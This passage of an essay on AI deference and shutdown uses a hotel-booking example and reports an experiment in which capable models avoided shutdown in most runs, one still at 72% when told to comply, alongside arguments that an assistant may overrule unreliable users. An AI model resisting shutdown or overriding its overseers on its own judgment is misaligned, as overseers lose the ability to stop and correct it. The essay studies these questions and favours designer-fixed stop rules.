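| Has read fake reviews that make the hotel seem 50 worse | 28 | 5.5 |
| For comparison: Rob books at once | 40 | 10 |

When Rob's belief is right, waiting is worse than acting for all four versions of Alice. When his belief is wrong, waiting helps a lot if she sometimes errs and slightly if she is slow. Waiting does harm if she is absent or misled, because even a badly calibrated Rob chooses better than an Alice who doesn't answer or who believes a rival hotel's lies.

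An obedient assistant also needs to know whom to obey, because otherwise it will obey a thief who can issue commands just as it obeys the owner. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of AI agents and lets each agent validate the request before deciding whether to halt. Validation can detect an impostor, but not whether the real operator has been deceived.

### Should deference depend on competence?

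Milli et al. and Neth accept that an assistant can be right to overrule an unreliable person, such as the toddler in the self-driving car. Carey and Everitt, who set out to define human control, accept that users sometimes make harmful requests and that designers must then limit those users' control.

Thorstad adds that an assistant which weighs commands as evidence may be safer than its critics think. A human's request to shut down is a credible sign that something terrible may happen otherwise, so an agent that cares about the outcome has reason to stop. Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When a prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but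 only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by DeepMind researchers, all three models tested stopped resisting once the instructions explained exactly how to comply. Thorstad takes this to suggest that clear, well-motivated requests mostly work. The results also mean that these models' compliance depended on how well a person worded the request.

The opposing view is that the assistant shouldn't be the one to judge the person's competence. Thorstad's argument works only if the assistant gives some chance to carrying on being a disaster, and Carey's faulty assistant doesn't, since it expects a value of at least 2 either way. A last-resort switch has to work even when the assistant has already heard the objection and dismissed it. On this view, wrongly obeying a "stop" usually loses only the value of the task, while wrongly ignoring one can do any amount of harm. But stopping can sometimes do more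 harm than that. Carey and Everitt mention a system in charge of an electricity network, which could be dangerous to switch off suddenly.

In the hotel example, whether a designer should decide in advance to make Rob always wait for Alice depends on how often she errs, how long she takes to reply, and how likely Rob's belief is to have the design fault. Suppose Alice errs 5% of the time. If Rob's belief is sound, waiting loses 1.55 compared with booking at once. If it has the fault, waiting gains 6.7. The designer should therefore make Rob wait if the chance of the fault is more than 1.55/8.25, or about 19%. With an error rate of 2%, the threshold falls to about 4%. If Alice takes ten hours to reply, it rises to 95%, and if she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worse whether or not Rob is faulty.

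So competence still matters, but someone other than the assistant can assess it. Designers can decide beforehand who may stop the system, which actions require it to wait, and what it does if nobody replies. They can then build it so that it can't change those decisions based on its own confidence. Designers can make mistakes too, but unlike Rob, they can allow for the possibility that Rob's beliefs are faulty.
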